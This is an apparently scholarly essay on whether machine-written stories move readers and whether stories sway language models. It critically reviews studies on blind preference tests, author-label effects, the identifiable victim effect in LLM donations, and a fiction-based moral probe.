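Zgliczyński-Cuber (2025), in *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis*, suggests that suitably designed systems, which he calls ethical resonators, could study moral material from many cultures and periods and discover "moral meta-patterns" that people can't see because of their biology and upbringing. This proposal is at the opposite extreme from the claim that algorithms can't have moral intuition. He uses "resonance" to mean a kind of cognitive alignment between the system and these patterns. It doesn't require consciousness, so it differs from moral resonance in a reader, which is a felt response.

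The proposed system would work at three levels, first finding regularities in moral texts, then abstracting rules from them, and finally looking for meta-patterns that connect different systems of rules. A meta-pattern would have to appear in different cultures, be consistent, yield judgements about new cases and stay stable over time. Zgliczyński-Cuber predicts that sufficiently complex systems will come to recognise such patterns, and that the patterns will carry over between cultures and be more coherent than existing ethical systems.

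The hypothesis is untested. Zgliczyński-Cuber says the research he cites on abstract patterns comes from formal fields such as mathematics, and that its extension to ethics "remains hypothetical". He also acknowledges that no system can yet examine its own moral reasoning as fully as he envisages.

Some of the tests he suggests would be weak. One checks whether independent AI systems arrive at the same patterns, but systems trained on much the same text could agree because they share its biases. Another counts the ethical traditions in which a pattern appears. The subordination of women appears in many traditions, so a pattern can be widespread without being a moral insight. Anyone who interprets loosely enough can also find "reciprocity" in any tradition, as Campbell could find the hero's journey in any myth.

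His requirement that a pattern predict judgements in new contexts is more promising. Researchers could leave one tradition's stories and judgements out of the training data, have the system state its pattern in advance, and test whether the pattern predicted those judgements better than existing theories did. Success would show that the system had found a real pattern in how people judge, but not whether they ought to judge that way, which Greene and Railton also treated as a separate question.

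## Whether machine-written stories move readers, and whether stories sway machines

Fletcher predicted that a computer could never write a story that moves anyone. To test this, researchers have to give machine-written stories to people and find out how they respond. Analysing the stories' structure isn't enough, because a well-made story may still fail to move its readers.

### Measuring whether a story moves someone

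Most researchers find out whether a story moved readers by asking them. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published a scale of *narrative transportation*, which measures how far a story absorbs its reader. Readers rate statements about whether they could picture the events, whether their minds wandered and whether they wanted to know how the story ended. A good thriller scores highly, so the scale can show that a story gripped a reader but not that it mattered to her morally.

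Questionnaires about being moved come closer to measuring moral resonance. One that Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested in 19 countries covers tears, warmth in the chest, closeness to other people, and whether respondents would call themselves moved or touched. It doesn't record what they were responding to, so a reader who weeps at the gate because his grandfather grew pears could get the same score as one who weeps because the old man kept his word.

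Researchers can also film people's skin for goosebumps, which shows when a response happens. In 2017, Eugen Wassiliwizky and colleagues did this with people listening to poems and found that chills clustered near the ends of lines, stanzas and whole poems. The same method could show whether readers of the orchard story respond at the line about the gate or a page earlier. But cold air also causes goosebumps, and many people feel moved without getting them.

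*Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (Harel-Canada et al., 2024) proposes a scale for stories written by language models. Readers rate a story for authenticity, engagement, narrative complexity, and the emotion and empathy it provokes. The scale covers more than the other measures, but readers are partly rating the story rather than their own state, so a teacher who has marked forty essays could give a story full marks for depth while feeling nothing.

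In their survey, Liu and colleagues recommend measuring such attributes separately instead of looking for one benchmark of narrative quality. Most experiments on machine writing have measured which of two texts readers prefer, which is easier.

### Blind comparisons

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked more than 1,600 people to tell poems by ten well-known poets from imitations by GPT-3.5. The participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another group rated the imitations more highly than the real poems. Porter and Machery suspected that people who rarely read poetry found the imitations easier to follow and mistook the difficulty of the originals for incoherence. *LLM or Human* (2026) cites the study for the claim that readers mistake machine writing for human writing more often than the reverse.

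*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a harder test. The researchers paid 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages by the author. For 30 living authors, they also *fine-tuned* (further trained) a copy of GPT-4o on that author's complete works.

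The trained writers judged the passages in pairs, though never their own, and so did 516 college-educated general readers. Nobody knew which passages came from a machine. Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the machine passage's odds of being chosen with the human passage's. If readers choose the machine passage with probability $p$, then

$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2.$$

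Squaring the odds makes the preferences look more lopsided than they were. An odds ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the machine about 74% of the time, not eight times as often.

| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio (share choosing the machine) | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio (share choosing the machine) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
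| Trained writers, better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' verdict, and clichés seem to be part of the reason. Before fine-tuning, clichés explained about a sixth of the writers' dislike of passages that detection software could recognise as machine-written. Afterwards, clichés explained almost none of it, and the software missed 97% of the machine passages.

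The result concerns style and quality, and nobody asked the readers whether a passage had moved them. The human competitors were also imitating other authors, so a fine-tuned model that won had beaten another writer's imitation of Han Kang rather than Han Kang's own writing. The instructions also described in detail what happened in a real passage by the author being imitated. If that passage had been the end of the orchard story, the instructions would have included the old man's mention of the gate. That choice of detail gives the scene much of its weight, and a human author would already have made it.

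In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) left more of the invention to the model. They had GPT-4o reduce ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition, each about 500 words long, to one-sentence premises. GPT-4o then wrote a new story from each premise without seeing the original. Readers who didn't know the source of each story generally enjoyed the machine's stories more.

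Readers also found many of the machine's stories kitschier than the human ones, though this depended on what they took "kitsch" to mean. Of the 101 readers in the main study, 35 understood it as sentimental or emotionally manipulative writing, and they called the machine's story kitschier 85% of the time. The 22 who understood it as bad art did so only 32% of the time. One of the human stories follows a drunk man on a park bench who once lost track of his daughter in a playground. In GPT-4o's version, a man sits with a whiskey bottle and a stuffed lion, and by the end he begins to think he could honour his daughter's memory by changing himself.

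*Fabula* (2026) cites interviews and analyses in which professional writers make the same complaint, objecting to clichés, missing subtext, and predictable, overly moralistic endings. A model that wrote the orchard story this way might have the old man reflect, on his way home, on what the pear trees had taught him about loyalty.

Readers in another blind comparison, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), found human and machine stories largely indistinguishable. Of eleven qualities, only authenticity and elaboration differed significantly, both in the machine's favour. With eleven comparisons, one or two differences could be due to chance. A language model that scored the same stories, also without being told their source, gave significantly different scores on all eleven qualities and strongly favoured the machine stories. So a developer who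 uses a model as a judge may conclude that machine stories are better when human readers can hardly tell the difference.

Some weaknesses in models' stories show up only when many are read together. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reviews evidence that models repeat plot elements across stories, while human plots rarely recur. One story about a faithful steward may move a reader, but by the twentieth she could probably predict what he would say. The same review cites a 2024 study in which models' stories passed three to ten times fewer tests of creativity than professionals' stories did, but those models are now old.

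People's actions after reading may be better evidence than their ratings. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that donation appeals written by language models outperformed those written by people. This shows that machine writing can affect decisions with a moral side, though a reader may give because an appeal is clear rather than because it moved her.

Fletcher's description of machine writing as "word soups" no longer fits the writing in these comparisons. His claim that it leaves readers unmoved also looks unlikely, since many readers enjoy it and some find it so emotional that it feels manipulative. But none of the comparisons used the scales that measure being moved or recorded goosebumps, so the evidence against that claim is still indirect.

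### What readers believe about the author

A reader's response may change when she learns that a machine wrote the story. To separate the effect of the text from the effect of this information, a researcher needs to vary both. Suppose readers gave these average ratings, which are invented, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Labelled as human | Labelled as machine |
|---|---|---|
| Human story | 5 | 4 |
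| Machine story | 6 | 5 |

The machine's text is a point better, but the machine label lowers its score by a point, so if each story carried its true label, both would score 5 and would seem equally good. Blind tests like those of Chakrabarty and colleagues measure only the effect of the text. Porter and Machery also measured the effect of the label, and found that people rated poems lower when told that a machine had written them.

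In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) varied only the author label on AI-written stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two cheerful summer stories of about 200 words each, and 254 Americans each read one. Some saw the story credited to J. Taylor, "an American short fiction writer", some saw it credited to the AI system Claude, and some saw no author. The average of four ratings, including enjoyment and originality, was 4.72 out of 7 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

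The label had a very large effect on how long readers thought the story took to write. They estimated about 148 minutes for J. Taylor and about 6 for Claude. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large guesses.) Readers who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more, with a correlation of 0.29. Perhaps they value effort, or perhaps they assume that a story they like took longer to write.

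The experiment doesn't rule out a modest penalty for machine authorship. Judging by the published averages and their spread, the true difference between the two labels could plausibly be from about 0.6 points in J. Taylor's favour to 0.2 in Claude's. Todasco and Cesare also excluded 43 people who couldn't remember which author they had been given. These people were more common in one of the human-labelled groups, so the remaining groups were no longer quite random. People who disliked AI were also less willing to recommend the story under Claude's name, while people who liked AI showed no such reluctance, a difference that doesn't appear in the average.

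A pleasant 200-word story about summer also gives readers little reason to care who wrote it. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) finds that readers' reactions to AI use depend a good deal on the purpose of the text. People tended to think an author more competent when they learned that the author had used AI for persuasive or imaginative writing, but they reacted very badly when the text was a personal message.

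In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), people read stories about a local issue and only then learned whether an AI had written them. Many who heard that an AI had written them said their feelings hadn't changed. Some who heard that no AI was involved said the voices now seemed more genuine. The first group had just reported their feelings and may have wanted to appear consistent. They also had reason to think that the quotations in the stories still came from real community members.

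### Whether literature needs a writer who has lived

Moller, in *Why AI Will Never Write Good Literature*, argues that a model can't write with human feeling because it has no body in which to feel language. A human writer drops a phrase because it feels lifeless to say, and knows that a published sentence may later embarrass her, while a model risks nothing by what it writes. Moller concedes that models represent literary style extraordinarily well, and co-wrote a 2025 paper showing that they can distinguish passages by style as well as by topic. Moller still thinks that their prose is fluent but weightless, and that a reader senses almost immediately "that no one is there".

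The last part is a prediction about readers, and the evidence for it is mixed. Trained writers preferred the prompted models' work only about a quarter of the time, which fits the prediction. Their response to the fine-tuned models does not fit, since those models also lack bodies. Moller could answer that 450 words is too short for the lack of a body to show. That may be right, and a blind test with whole novels would be a fair way to check.

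The argument may also be about what a reader's response depends on. This could be the words alone, what she believes about the author, or a real connection with a person who has lived through something. Some unusual cases separate these possibilities.

In 1995 Binjamin Wilkomirski published *Fragments*, which he presented as a memoir of his childhood in Nazi concentration camps. It moved many readers and won prizes. Investigators later established that he had spent the war in Switzerland. His readers' grief therefore depended on the words and on their false belief that he had survived the camps, and could not have depended on a connection with a real survivor. Many readers reasonably felt betrayed when they learned the truth, because they had thought they were grieving for a real child.

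Readers of fiction don't make that assumption, and they often accept a writer who lacks the relevant experience. Stephen Crane had never seen a battle when he wrote *The Red Badge of Courage* (1895), but some veterans assumed that he had. Moller could reply, as Véliz might, that Crane had at least known fear. That may explain how he could write the book, but a model has access to accounts by thousands of people who had known fear. Again, only readers can show whether such second-hand material is good enough to move them.

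A real connection matters most when, for example, a widow receives a beautiful letter of condolence from a friend and later learns that he had a model write it. The letter did comfort her, but she had valued it partly because she thought he had sat down and remembered her husband. If she had never found out, she would have stayed comforted but been wrong about something important to her. This fits the hostile reactions to AI in personal messages.

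Some people likewise want to know that a novelist saw how an old man behaves when he gives up what he has guarded for eleven years, and thought it worth telling them. A machine's story can't give them that, even if it makes them cry. So Moller's argument describes well one thing literature can be, a communication between people who have something to lose. It is a weaker basis for predicting what readers will feel when they don't know who wrote the page.

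### Borrowed and engineered resonance

*The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) argues that models inevitably inherit the narrative conventions that human writers have refined over centuries to hold an audience. On this view, if a model writes a line that affects people as the line about the gate does, it is reusing techniques from writers who had buried friends and kept promises.

People can also engineer resonance by predicting how readers will respond and shaping the text to get that response. Developers do this in a general way when they train models on people's ratings. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) does it deliberately for fiction, guiding a model's story along a planned course of reader response and checking the predicted responses against human ratings.

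Klinge and colleagues combine the two ideas to argue that models produce kitsch. They rely on the philosopher Tomáš Kulka, who holds that kitsch depicts something that already stirs people, in a form they recognise at once, and adds nothing to what they associate with it. An Eiffel Tower fridge magnet, for example, reminds its owner of a happy week in Paris but is worthless to anyone who has no feelings about the place. Klinge and colleagues think models will almost necessarily write kitsch, because predicting the next token favours conventional phrases and training on ratings favours whatever pleases most people.

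It is too strong to say that machine writing is "almost necessarily" conventional, because after several paragraphs in an unusual style, the likely next token is unusual too. Fine-tuning on one author reduced the clichés that had put off the trained writers, but it did so by making the model borrow more heavily from that author. The result is therefore better evidence against the complaint that machine writing is conventional than against the complaint that it depends on other people's work.

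Human writers borrow and engineer too. The faithful steward in the orchard story comes from older stories, and a novelist may cut a paragraph because it bored an audience. A human writer can also test a line on herself, which Moller thinks a machine cannot do, but readers see only the lines she keeps.

Kulka's last condition offers a more useful distinction, between stories that add to what readers already associate with their subject and stories that don't. Researchers could ask people to describe what someone gives up to keep a promise to the dead, have them read a human or a machine story about it, and ask again a week later. If the machine's stories made as many readers cry but left their descriptions unchanged, the tears would have come from what readers already felt about promises and death. If the descriptions became richer, it would be hard to dismiss the story as kitsch, even if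 a machine wrote it.

### When one child outweighs millions

Stories can also influence language models. A well-known example of their influence on people is the *identifiable victim effect*, a greater willingness to help one particular person than an equal or larger number of anonymous people. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, discussed four possible causes. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave more to Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, than to famine victims described only by statistics.

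*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reports a donation experiment run on 16 language models in March and April 2026. The prompts told each model that it had earned $5 for completing a survey and could give any whole number of dollars to a charity. Some prompts described a child such as Rokia, and others gave figures about millions of hungry people. Over 3,726 trials, the average gift was $4.06 when the prompt described a child and $3.79 when it gave the figures.

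Raiyan expresses this gap as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation $s$, which measures how much the individual gifts vary:

$$d=\frac{4.06-3.79}{s}\approx\frac{0.27}{1.22}\approx 0.22.$$

An earlier analysis of 41 results from human experiments found a $d$ of about 0.10 for a single identified victim. Raiyan therefore calls the models' effect about twice the human one, but elsewhere calls it "comparable". Neither description means much, because $s$ in a human experiment mostly reflects differences between people, while for a single model it reflects how much the answer changes when a researcher asks again or rewords the question. If a model nearly always gives the same answer, $s$ is tiny and even a small gap produces a large $d$. This is why Llama 3 70B reached a $d$ of 6.37 in one of Raiyan's experiments.

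The models also varied widely around the average. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 strongly favoured the child ($d$ = 1.56), while GPT-5.2 favoured the millions ($d$ = −0.85). Claude Opus 4.6 also leaned towards the millions, but not by a statistically significant amount. Two models gave the full $5 every time, whoever needed it. Raiyan attributes the effect to the training that turns models into assistants, because the assistant version of Llama 3 70B showed a much larger effect than the version without that training (1.38 against 0.47). This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 has had such training too.

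Asking the models to reason had a surprising result:

| Instruction | Average gift to the child | Average gift to the millions | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

In the 2007 research, people who did arithmetic beforehand gave less to Rokia and no more to the others. By contrast, ordinary step-by-step reasoning made the models more generous to the child. Raiyan suggests that each sympathetic sentence a model writes makes another more likely, but hasn't yet checked this against the models' reasoning. Thinking about lives per dollar closed the gap mainly by raising gifts to the millions, so it didn't make the models callous.

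The models could define the effect in 94.5% of cases when asked, but reading an explanation of it didn't reduce the effect. They gave the child as much as before and the millions about 18 cents less.

Many of the models could define the identifiable victim effect, which raises the facsimile problem again, since a model that had read about such studies could produce the expected result by imitation. The prompts reuse Rokia, the charity and the $5 from an experiment that textbooks have described for years. In nine of the ten experiments, the models were also told to answer as a participant in a behavioural economics study would. A large 2023 replication by Maximilian Maier and colleagues makes imitation more plausible. It found no effect in people's hypothetical donations, so many of the models may be behaving more like the people described in textbooks than like actual people.

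### Being swayed and feeling the weight

Raiyan also had the models rate how upset and sympathetic they felt. A statistical analysis attributed about 27% of the effect of identifying a victim to self-rated distress, and Raiyan compares this with evidence that distress drives people's gifts. But the models gave the ratings after naming the amount, so the written ratings can't have caused the gift, though some earlier state inside the model might have influenced both. Raiyan also admits that what such ratings measure is unclear, since a model may be writing what people usually report.

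Even a large and reliable effect on how much a model gives would show only that the story swayed it, not that the story had any felt weight for it. These can occur separately in people. A fundraiser who has learned that appeals with a child's name bring in more money will use one every time, and may feel nothing when he does. A judge may be deeply moved by a defendant's story and still pass the sentence that the law requires.

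Things unrelated to a story's meaning can also sway a model. Some models ranked moral wrongs differently when the order of two options changed, but nobody would say that the order had moved them. In a story, though, an event's weight depends on when it happens, and the line about the gate would lose most of its force if the old man had arrived the previous week.

One of Raiyan's experiments comes a little closer to this. The prompt began with "a person in need" and added details one at a time. Adding the child's age raised the average gift by 38 cents, but adding her sex, name and home town lowered it to $3.27. A full account of her circumstances raised it to $3.62, so the models weren't just responding to the presence of a name. But the full account may have worked because it described greater need. A better test would keep the child and her biography the same while changing what had happened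 to her. If the gifts followed those changes, the models would be responding to the events of the story, though that wouldn't show that they felt anything.

### Novels as a test of moral depth

Flynn (2026), in *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe*, tries to gauge a model's response to a story by asking about it. Flynn thinks models can give learned answers to trolley problems but can't so easily fake a response to fiction that has no correct answer. The material comes from Flynn's own series of science fiction novels. In one strand, a robot child called Tess lives for years with a damaged hand because her family can't afford to repair it. In another, a maker builds an army of robots called Aeons that are incapable of hope. After reading, each model answers eight questions, such as whether Tess's acceptance of her injury was wisdom or limitation, and whether the model itself is an Aeon.

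The answers could earn up to three points each for tolerating moral tension, engaging with the details, reflecting on the model's own nature, and taking the story's religious ideas seriously. Among the 13 systems, Claude scored 12 out of 12, Grok and GPT-OSS-120B 11, ChatGPT 9, Gemini 4, and Mistral 7B about 3.

Using an unfamiliar story was sensible, but the scores are very weak evidence. Each comes from a single session. The paper states in one place that Claude did the main scoring and in another that Flynn did it without Claude. This contradiction matters because Claude got the highest score and had also helped prepare the paper. In a check on the scoring, one answer received 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 3.

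For an extra question, Flynn used two other models as judges and reports that they ranked six systems in the same order, a rank correlation of 1.00. But the published scores give a correlation of about 0.86, allowing for ties. Gemini Pro gave Claude, Grok and Copilot 9 points each, while Copilot Pro gave them 12, 11 and 9. The correlation is still high, but the six systems included other versions of the judges.

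Flynn considers the strongest result to be that four systems' scores didn't change at all after they were told that this was a test of moral depth. This suggests that they weren't adjusting their answers for the examiner, but it doesn't show that their ordinary answers are more than imitation, since a good imitator could be just as consistent.

The scale has a bias that better scoring wouldn't remove, because it gives the most points for leaving a moral tension unresolved. One question is what difference there is, if any, between enslaved people and Tess's family, who feel love and pain, own nothing, and serve a human household with no prospect of freedom. A reader might answer firmly that there is no difference that matters and that the arrangement is monstrous. She would score lower than a model whose answer left the question open, although she may have felt the weight of the story more.

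Flynn calls for independent raters and stories by other authors. The test would also need human readers, to show what score a person moved by Tess would get. It would need altered versions of the story too, such as one in which Tess's family has the money for the repair but spends it on a new carriage. A model that still praised her patience in the same words would be responding to the sort of thing people write about suffering children, and hardly at all to what happened to Tess.
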